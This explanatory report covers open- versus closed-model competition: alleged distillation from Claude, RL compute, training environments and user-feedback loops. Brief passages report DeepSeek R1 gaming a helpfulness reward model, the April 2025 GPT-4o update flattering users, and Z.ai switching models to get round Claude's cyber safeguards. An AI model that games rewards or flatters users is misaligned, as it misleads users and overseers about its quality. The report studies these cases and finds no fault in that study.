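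Lambert writes in Interconnects that researchers have seen many cases of a particular teacher unexpectedly making the student worse. He considers distillation a research problem in itself and expects Chinese laboratories to be innovating on it. However, none of these experiments used a student close to the size of Kimi K3. A developer with a model of that size has very few stronger teachers available, and until recently most of them were closed.

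### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI began raising concerns about DeepSeek shortly after R1 came out. In a memo to a US House committee in February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new methods to evade OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). DeepSeek's researchers had already responded to the central charge in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed their paper on R1, by stating that R1 had not learned from copied OpenAI reasoning, though the web pages used to pretrain its base model included text written by OpenAI's models.

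Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report adds campaigns by other companies and much larger numbers.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Main uses, according to Anthropic |
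|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Data for SFT and reinforcement learning, judging |
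| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | Relayed customer requests, reasoning traces |
| Z.ai | 17 days, June–July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Mostly cleaning up copied reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Relayed customer requests, reasoning traces |

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to companies based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some of the February cases, observations by other companies. For Moonshot, it says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is reasonable evidence about who sent the requests, although outsiders cannot inspect the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells the competing product and cites these campaigns to argue for export controls on chips.

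The counts are a poor measure of how much any model improved. One long agent task can take dozens of exchanges, so 151 million exchanges may represent far fewer tasks. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to tidy up text it had already collected. Alibaba sent Claude more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot over the same three months, yet in July Interconnects AI ranked Moonshot third among developers by their best model and Alibaba eighth. Some of Alibaba's data may have gone into later models, and the two companies' base models also differ.

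A small number of exchanges does not necessarily mean a small effect. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. He thought this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since the whole SFT set for Olmo 3 has 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, which he dismissed as negligible, would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens at the same rate, nearly as much as Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1. Their content makes a large effect less likely, since some of them involved grading and rewriting politically sensitive answers. By July, DeepSeek was sending about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks as Anthropic had counted in February.

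### Requests passed on to Claude

Anthropic also alleges a form of borrowing that involves no training. According to its September report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and displayed the replies as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same for selected users of coding agents such as Claude Code. Anthropic says both companies also saved exchanges for training.

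If this is true, some people who thought they were judging Kimi or DeepSeek were judging Claude. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, points out that anyone who wants to know what Kimi can do must first establish which model carried out the task. Evaluators can rule out the problem by running the downloaded weights themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Tests and reports of daily use that rely on a developer's own service are more vulnerable to it. There is no sign that Moonshot or DeepSeek relayed benchmark questions to Claude.

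林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment on these allegations when Bloomberg asked, and that DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours. China's commerce ministry had just called related charges by US agencies groundless. China's embassy had also dismissed an earlier White House memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. But The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator opened an investigation into whether the two companies had sent sensitive user data to Claude. The investigation concerns data security, so it isn't evidence either way on whether Claude's answers improved the companies' models.

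### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

The most prominent claim about a single model concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. Within a week of its launch in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who objected that there was no evidence for this. In September, US authorities also alleged that Moonshot had used Fable 5 data for both SFT and reinforcement learning, and GPT-4o data for the earlier Kimi K2 (Caixin Global, 2026, *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*).

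Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes him joking that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. The Fable date is disputable, because Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, although it was unavailable for much of the time until 1 July. His argument also depends on distillation having to begin with pretraining. A developer could instead train an almost finished model on another model's outputs, and Ai2 needed only nine days for all of Olmo 3's post-training. Kimi K3 is much larger, so the timing still makes it unlikely that Fable shaped more than the last stages.

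Anthropic's account gives limited support to the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable. It mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, but its description of Moonshot's campaign names only Opus as a target. Moonshot could have learned a good deal from Opus, in which case it would have used distillation as alleged, but from a different model.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites Kimi K3's weak results on cyber exploits as indirect evidence of distillation from Claude. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests, so a model trained mostly on Claude's outputs would have seen few good examples. Z.ai's later conduct fits this explanation. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills because of these safeguards and turned to models it thought were less protected before releasing GLM-5.3. But Moonshot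 may have put less effort into cyber training. Anthropic also reports from its own experiments that distillation can improve cyber ability even when the copied exchanges contain little about cybersecurity. If that holds for Kimi K3, a lack of cyber examples is a poor explanation for its low score.

Researchers have also looked for traces of other models in a model's behaviour. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes a study that found behaviour in Kimi models and GLM-5.2 consistent with training on closed models' hidden reasoning, though co-author Joachim Schaeffer stressed that "there's no proof". Such traces can suggest that another model's text entered the training data, but not whether it came from a covert campaign, a purchased dataset or the open web, or how many benchmark points it added. For example, Olmo models have sometimes called themselves ChatGPT, but that is not a measure of how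 good they are.

### How large is the effect?

In a joint advisory quoted by CyberScoop, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI take the strongest position, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats it as one of the main ways around China's shortage of computing power. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. These judgements rest largely on the scale and persistence of the distillation campaigns. Such effort presumably means that the companies benefit from distillation, but the benefit might be only a modest saving.

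Lambert thinks distillation helps but is not crucial, mainly because the best models now need reinforcement learning at scale, in which a model must learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts uses most of the compute, and another model's outputs cannot replace them. The Zyphra essay also argues that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which then produces the real gains. After Kimi K3's release, Lambert wrote that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He pointed to Moonshot's claim that K3 turned compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. But Moonshot credits better data as well as a new architecture for that gain, so distilled data may still have contributed.

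Amazon's Rufus-Air, which was trained partly on examples from other developers' models, gained most of its lead on Terminal-Bench before its coding-agent stage, so training before that stage can matter a lot. Such examples can evidently supply much of the improvement for a developer behind the frontier. This result doesn't show whether they do so for a model as strong as Kimi K3.

In May 2026, the policy researcher Miles Brundage observed that the issue lacked good quantitative analysis. Epoch AI had made the best attempt a month earlier, when it asked how far distillation could make up for having a tenth of a leading laboratory's compute. Besides the R1 results, it considered Olmo 3, which beat comparable models with a sixth of the training tokens, and GPT-5 mini, which probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5 but loses only about 56% of votes against it. Epoch AI's "weak"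 guess was that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it.

A rough conversion into months shows how much that guess matters. At the rates seen in the Llama 3.1 family, five times the compute is worth about 3.5 to 9 ECI points. The best closed score rose by about one point a month between December 2024 and April 2026, so a fivefold saving would be worth about 3 to 9 months, roughly the whole measured lag of open-weight models.

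That would be an upper bound on what they owe to closed models, because Epoch AI's examples compare distillation with no distillation. A developer cut off from Claude could still use its own larger models or another company's open weights. The quantity in dispute is

borrowed part = S(trained with closed-model data) − S(trained with the best available substitute),

where S is the score of otherwise identical models. As open-weight models improve, so does the substitute, and the borrowed part should shrink. Anthropic comes closest to having measured something like this. It says that in its own research distillation gave "significant uplift" in agent tasks, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures and does not mention a comparison with open teachers.

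Blocking access would also test the effect. Anthropic strengthened its detection with Fable 5 in June and has since banned many of the accounts. If closed-model data were decisive, open-weight models should start to fall behind. In Interconnects AI, Lambert predicts that changes in access to distillation will not determine the balance between open and closed models. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about a month closer to the closed frontier at its release in November than Kimi K3 had been. This is only weak evidence for Lambert's view, since Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro on data it had already collected or found other ways to get access.

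### Recipes without a closed teacher

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, without any teacher model, applying reinforcement learning with checkable answers directly to the V3 base model. In DeepSeek's original report, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its outputs mixed languages and were hard to read, and DeepSeek added SFT examples for R1 partly to fix this. The experiment is good evidence that strong mathematical reasoning does not require copied traces, but not that the same is true of agent work or ordinary conversation.

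Most open projects use an open-weight teacher instead. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) lists several models trained this way, including Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which learned from 30 million examples generated by the May 2025 version of R1. R1's licence explicitly permits training other models on its outputs, whereas closed developers' terms forbid using theirs to train competing models. However, someone has to supply the computing power to run the teacher. Lambert says that Ai2 used millions of GPU hours on the American supercomputer Frontier, along with donated cloud credits, to make synthetic data for Olmo 3.

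A recipe that uses an open teacher may still depend indirectly on a closed model, if the teacher was itself trained with one. The table shows where closed models are used, or may be used, in several of these recipes.

| Recipe | Source of model-written examples | Where a closed model appears |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Open models, plus models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Directly, in the data and as judge |
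| Weak Qwen pairs in the delta learning experiments | Small Qwen 2.5 models, no judge | In the SFT model that the experiments started from |
| OpenThoughts' final model | QwQ-32B | Unknown, because QwQ's training data is private |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, INTELLECT-3 | DeepSeek R1 | One step back if OpenAI's accusation is right, which DeepSeek denies |
| R1-Zero | None | In web text used to pretrain the base model |

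Publishing a model's training data therefore does not fully show where its abilities came from. Anyone can inspect the 30 million examples used to train Nvidia's model, but not the training data of R1, which generated them. With a fully open teacher such as Olmo 3, the teacher's training data could be inspected too, but Olmo 3 is more than a year behind the closed frontier. Even then, some closed-model text would remain in the pretraining data. A developer could exclude nearly all of it by using only text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the resulting model would lack information about software and research published since.

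## How do reinforcement learning compute and environments compare?

A developer with a good teacher model still needs compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and environments to train its own model in. DeepSeek and Ai2 have published figures for their RL compute. For closed labs, outsiders have only a few growth rates and some reports of what the labs spend on environments.

### Where the computing goes

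Each step of reinforcement learning has three parts: the model writes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the average of its group:

advantage of attempt i = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G),

where R is the reward and G the number of attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With 16 attempts per task, this happens 72% of the time if the model's success rate is 2%, and 44% of the time if it is 95%. Developers therefore need tasks of the right difficulty, and they need new ones as the model improves.

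Generating attempts usually takes much longer than updating the weights. A model writes its tokens one after another, but training can process all the tokens of a finished attempt at once. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that generation took 68,500 GPU hours for Ai2's Olmo 3 Think 32B, and updating took 27,400. These figures understate the difference, because the chips reserved for updating spent about 75% of their time waiting for attempts. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and a few very long ones could delay the rest.

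Agent tasks need even longer attempts because the model may call tools many times. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, an article by Mechanize, which sells RL environments, assumes 500,000 tokens per attempt, up to 50 times Olmo's average. The chips may also sit idle while a program compiles or a web page loads.

The computing resources needed for grading depend on the task. Comparing a number with the correct answer takes almost none. Testing a repaired program requires an isolated computer to run it on, and grading a report against a rubric usually requires another language model.

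Developers can reduce waiting by training asynchronously, so that some chips keep generating while others update the weights. Senghaas and colleagues built the training software for INTELLECT-3 this way. Ai2 did the same for Olmo 3, but generation still took about eight times as long as the corresponding update. With asynchronous training, some attempts also come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which can make training unstable.

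### Disclosed budgets

DeepSeek's reports show how quickly its post-training compute grew. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining V3 took 2.664 million GPU hours and post-training took only 5,000. DeepSeek released R1 a month later but did not disclose how much compute its training used until September 2025. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and training R1 took another 80 hours. With 5,000 GPU hours for preparing SFT data, the total was about 147,000 GPU hours. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives only a ratio, putting post-training compute at more than 10% of pretraining compute.

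The figures for OpenAI and xAI come from the introduction to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), which cites the companies' own announcements.

| Model | RL or post-training compute | Share of pretraining | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 5,000 H800 hours, all post-training | 0.2% | Developer's accounts |
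| DeepSeek R1-Zero (January 2025) | About 101,000 H800 hours | 3.8% | Calculated from the developer's chip count and duration |
| DeepSeek R1, including R1-Zero (January 2025) | About 147,000 H800 hours | 5.5% | As above |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | 95,900 H100 hours | 9.1% | Measured separately for generation and updating |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) | More than about 266,000 H800 hours | Over 10% | Developer's ratio; hours inferred from V3's pretraining |
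| OpenAI o3 (2025) | More than 10 times o1's | Unknown | Developer's claim, second-hand; no absolute figure |
| Grok 4 (2025) | A similar increase over Grok 3 | Unknown | Developer's claim, second-hand; no absolute figure |

The hours for V3.2 are the least certain of DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek trained the model on nearly a trillion more tokens before post-training, so the pretraining compute behind its 10% figure may be higher than V3's. The report also applies that figure to all post-training in one place and to RL alone in another.

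Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo's first round of RL lasted about five days and was followed by 21 more days on 224 GPUs for Olmo 3.1, or about 113,000 GPU hours for the second run. Morrison and colleagues give a total equal to about 18 days on 224 GPUs, so the two figures probably cover much of the same training and should not be added together. By either count, this fully open project used about a tenth as much compute for RL as for pretraining. That is close to DeepSeek's share in the same month, though DeepSeek's budget was more than twice as large in GPU hours.

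These budgets leave out most of the experiments that come before a final run. Across all the Olmo 3 models, Morrison and colleagues count 1.41 million GPU hours of RL, of which the final runs used only 8%. Including experiments for both RL and pretraining raises RL compute from 9% to 35% of pretraining compute. At the $2 per GPU hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, all this RL would cost about $2.8 million, slightly more than the $2.75 million they estimate for the whole 56-day training of Olmo 3 Think 32B.

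The growth rates for closed models are weak evidence of how much their developers now spend on RL. When o3 was OpenAI's newest reasoning model, SemiAnalysis described labs' RL spending as generally small, so a tenfold increase may have started from a low level. Lambert writes in Interconnects that how labs divide compute between pretraining and post-training is the hardest decision to get them to reveal, because it shows where they expect progress.

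### Predicting what more compute will buy

For most of this period, developers could not tell in advance whether a longer RL run would be worth its cost. Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU hours looking for a way to predict it. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and held back 1,000 of the problems for testing. The success rate R on those problems followed a saturating curve:

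R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute used so far, R₀ the success rate at the start and A the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 4,000 GPU hours and B at 1. The model reaches 40% after 4,000 hours, 52% after 16,000 and about 58% after 64,000. The first fourfold increase in compute adds 12 points and the second adds less than 6.

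Some choices changed the ceiling. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A different loss function also raised it. Longer attempts and larger batches slowed early progress but led to better final results. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

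Other choices, such as the method of asynchronous training, the scaling of rewards and how the loss was averaged over attempts, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. The division is not clean, because arithmetic precision and the loss function made a large difference to a basic recipe, but undoing either one in the finished recipe hardly changed the ceiling. Three identical runs suggested a margin of error of 0.02, so many of the smaller differences could be noise.

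The curve can help a small project spot a bad recipe early. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 8,000 hours of several runs and correctly predicted their results at 16,000. In their largest run, the first 50,000 hours predicted the result at 100,000. A team could therefore train two recipes for a few thousand hours each and drop the one with the lower predicted ceiling, even if it was ahead at the time. At $2 per hour, 8,000 hours would cost $16,000 and 100,000 hours $200,000. The newer GB200 chips in the study rent for more, so the actual costs would be higher.

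Each fit applies only to one model and one set of training data, and it predicts success on new problems from the same collection. Results on a separate mathematics competition followed a similar trend, and the method also worked for a mixture of mathematics and code. But Khatri and colleagues leave agents that work over many turns to future research. A small team also cannot use the curve to estimate the gain from a better set of environments, and a prediction of good results at 100,000 hours is of little help to a team that has only 8,000.

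### Buying and building environments

The largest figure for environment spending comes from the news site The Information. It reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, according to *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, an Epoch AI article by Barber and Denain. Anthropic's actual spending is not known.

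Simple environments account for little of a budget that size. SemiAnalysis found more than 35 companies selling environments, some of which copy the interfaces of websites such as DoorDash so that agents can practise using them. A copy costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, but even 900 would cost only $18 million. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from environment companies and AI laboratories and found growing demand for office tasks, such as filing reports or using the sales software Salesforce.

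The interviewees were most worried about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader. DeepSeek ran into this with R1, which learned to get high scores from a helpfulness reward model while its performance on complex reasoning got worse. Environment builders have to test their graders repeatedly against models that search for such flaws, and the testing becomes harder to manage as they hire more people to write tasks.

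Mechanize argues that laboratories should pay well for good tasks because the computing to train on them costs even more. Its estimate for one task in one training run is

64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480,

or $2,400 if the laboratory uses the task in five runs. Mechanize has an obvious interest in high prices for tasks, and $15 is closer to what a customer pays for tokens than to what they cost a laboratory. The estimate also does not fit DeepSeek. At $480 each, training once on the roughly 85,000 agent tasks made for V3.2 would have cost about $41 million. DeepSeek's stated minimum for post-training, 10% of pretraining, comes to about $0.5 million at $2 per GPU hour. Its true budget may have been several times the minimum, but its attempts must also have been much shorter, cheaper or fewer than Mechanize assumes.

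Open-weight developers can also buy environments second-hand. Lambert writes that a few leading American laboratories pay "astronomical sums" for new environments and datasets, and that the laboratories behind them, often Chinese, later buy the same material at a steep discount. He gives no prices and names no sellers, so the claim rests on his account as an insider. Such resale makes economic sense because a task has no further training value for its first buyer once that buyer's frontier model solves it on every attempt. A weaker model may still fail the task half the time, which is when it can learn most from it.

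DeepSeek built most of its V3.2 tasks automatically: 50,275 for search, 24,667 for repairing software, 5,908 for solving problems with code and 4,417 for general agent work. The general tasks come from 1,827 artificial environments, which an agent created as follows:

1. Collect data on a subject, such as hotels and restaurants for a travel plan, and store it in a database.
2. Write tools for looking up the data.
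3. Write a simple task with a solution and a program that checks answers.
4. Make the task harder step by step, adding tools if necessary and revising the solution until it passes the check.

DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier version of the model succeeded 12% of the time and the best closed model succeeded 62% of the time. A developer can therefore use its own model to make tasks that the model can barely solve, without hiring people to write them.

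Public collections of training tasks are large in mathematics and much smaller for agents. The 53,000 problems in Khatri and colleagues' study are free to download. Public agent benchmarks usually contain a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes as far too few for training. Prime Intellect runs a public hub where developers can share environments, and Nvidia released some with Nemotron 3 Ultra. An open project could also follow the procedure DeepSeek has described for making its tasks, but it would have to pay for the computing.

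### Why legal work is harder to copy than coding

Coding tasks are unusually easy to make because GitHub already contains most of what they require. DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports, each paired with the code change that fixed the bug. The report serves as the task, the change as a solution, and the project's tests as the grader. An agent installed the software and ran the tests, and DeepSeek kept a case only if the fix made at least one failing test pass without breaking any others. DeepSeek got tens of thousands of environments this way without paying an expert to judge each one.

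Legal advice, company audits and medical care have no comparable public source. Lawyers' files and patients' records are confidential, and the finished work rarely comes with a test. Lambert adds that these tasks require specialist knowledge and often depend on professional software, which an environment builder would have to license or imitate.

Artificial tasks only partly solve this problem. DeepSeek's method works best when a task is hard to solve but easy to check. A program can check whether a travel plan stays within a budget and never repeats a restaurant. It can also check whether a set of accounts balances, but not whether the accountant was right to count a disputed payment as income. Someone with accounting training has to write the rubric for that, and hiring such people is expensive.

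Lambert therefore expects open-weight models to have more trouble keeping up in these fields than in coding, but acknowledges that there is very little evidence yet about how open and closed models compare there. Followers may also be able to buy professional environments later at a discount, as they do with other environments, unless the first buyer insists on exclusive rights.

### Why more compute has not meant a wider gap

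*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) raises the puzzle of why the gap was holding steady at about six months when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have vastly more resources than open-weight developers. A few months later, in Interconnects AI, Lambert was still surprised that the closed models' lead had not grown.

One explanation he suggests is that performance may rise with the logarithm of compute. If score = a + b log C for both sides, then

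score gap = b log(C_closed / C_open).

The score gap depends on the ratio between the two sides' compute budgets. If both use ten times as much compute, the difference between their budgets grows tenfold but the score gap stays the same. At the rates seen in the Llama 3.1 family, the average gap of 8 ECI points in early 2026 would correspond to between 4 and 40 times as much compute. This range is very rough because the rates describe pretraining in a single model family, but it shows that a steady gap is compatible with a very large compute advantage. For the gap to widen steadily, closed laboratories would have to increase their compute by a larger percentage than their followers do over the same period.

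Followers also need less compute than the first laboratory did to reach a given level. Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3, although it describes the data as thin. Some savings come from published studies such as Khatri and colleagues', and others from cheaper environments and distillation. Followers can also avoid some failed experiments. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs take only 10–23% of research compute at three major AI companies, so closed laboratories use much of their extra compute to find out what works. Followers still have to run some experiments themselves. Ai2 spent 82% of its compute for Olmo 3 on experiments, even though it could draw on a large published literature.

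The choice of benchmarks probably hides part of the closed laboratories' advantage. Lambert expects Chinese laboratories to keep up on any Intelligence Index test for which someone can build a similar environment. Closed laboratories spend part of their larger budgets on work that the index does not measure well. The longer lags on private benchmarks fit this explanation, though those tests also cover different skills.

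In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening, partly because open developers used too little compute for post-training. DeepSeek had an interest in this explanation, since it was introducing a model trained with more, and Epoch AI's measurements show at most a slight widening. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that its new model was 3 to 6 months behind the frontier in reasoning. CAISI estimated the same model's overall lag at about eight months.

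A steady compute ratio also depends on open-weight developers continuing to raise money. Lambert predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese laboratories could have funding trouble as early as the end of the year, and that the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later.

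## What do closed labs gain from repeated rounds and live users?

RL environments imitate how people use a model. A company with a popular product can also observe actual use, fix the failures it finds, release a new version and repeat the process. Closed labs have many more users than most open projects, so live use could give them an advantage that others can't get from a published recipe. Trials at Meta and at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found gains, mostly in how much people used a product or how often they accepted its suggestions, which few benchmarks measure.

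### One round of the loop

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a Llama model that Meta adapted for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After launch, a round went roughly as follows:

1. Release the current model and log its conversations. Remove private and unsafe material, drop near-duplicates and limit each character to 3% of the sample.
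2. Have trained annotators compare alternative answers, mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers.
3. Train a new reward model on these judgements and the older ones.
4. Sample several answers to recent prompts, keep the highest-scoring ones for SFT, then apply DPO and reinforcement learning.
5. Test the candidate on benchmarks and against the previous version.
6. Give it to about 10% of users for a week, keep another 10% on the old version, and compare how much the two groups use it.

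Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards. Seven of those eight increased engagement in the week-long trials. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (how much they did when they used them). Between the second and eighth versions, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

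General ability did not improve in the same way. The seventh version scored lower than Meta's general-purpose 70B model on all eight benchmarks that Nie and colleagues list, including 50.5 against 68.0 on MATH. A company can therefore gain a lot from live users without widening its lead on a capability index.

### Why preference data goes stale

A preference pair contains little information about a model's current mistakes once the model has stopped writing answers like those in the pair. Meta therefore collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. But old answers could still be useful as examples. Meta trained the third version only on answers sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhymes. Meta then trained later versions on the best answers from all earlier ones, which largely solved the problem.

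In each of Llama 3's six post-training rounds, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This makes sense because DPO directly changes the probabilities of the stored answers, so it works best on answers the model might still write. Meta also gave annotators harder prompts as the model improved.

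More rounds do not help if they add no new information. Meta found that training its 405B model on the model's own programming answers did not help and could make it worse. The team then ran the generated code, returned any errors to the model for revision and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

Nie and colleagues measured how well reward models predicted annotators' choices in later batches of data. The table shows the models' accuracy on logged conversations, where random guessing would score 50%.

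| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did much worse on batches it had not trained on. But the September model did no worse on the December batch than on the October one. If gradual changes in the chat model were the only cause, the September model's accuracy should have kept falling. Differences in the prompts or answers chosen for each batch may explain part of the drop. Either way, Meta needed recent judgements to predict recent preferences.

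A live trial gives more direct evidence that fresh data is valuable. Meta trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Nie and colleagues do not give a margin of error for this comparison.

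### Thumbs, hearts and the GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of user feedback as a signal came in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. OpenAI normally tests a candidate offline, has experts talk to it, runs safety evaluations, and then gives it to a small number of users to collect thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

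For this update, OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used in training. The offline results were good, and the users in the small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

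OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode does not show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training rewarded. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when such trials look good.

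Meta ran a more controlled experiment with the heart reactions that users can give its assistant's messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. In a live trial, a small weight increased hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. Both versions scored lower on the helpfulness and safety reward models, and too much weight on hearts could produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

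Such experiments need a lot of traffic. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so a million prompts yield roughly 1,000 hearts. A 9.7% increase in hearts is close to the smallest change that a trial with a million prompts per group could detect.

Meta's character team found similar problems with thumbs ratings. People seldom approved of a clarifying question, and they often gave a thumbs-up when the model was saying goodbye. The team therefore used predicted ratings only to help select SFT examples, and relied on trained annotators for the main reward. Meta had millions of users but still needed to pay people for judgements. The users mainly supplied realistic prompts and a way to test the results.

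Annotators' judgements can also mislead if a model is trained too hard on them. The twelfth version scored higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time on the reward model based on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on the one based on internal conversations. In the live trial, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

### Cursor's updates every few hours

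A programmer who accepts a suggestion or keeps an edit gives a signal that is more closely tied to the work than a heart. Cursor uses both. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

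0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

This kind of reinforcement learning requires data from the current model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the benefit was that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

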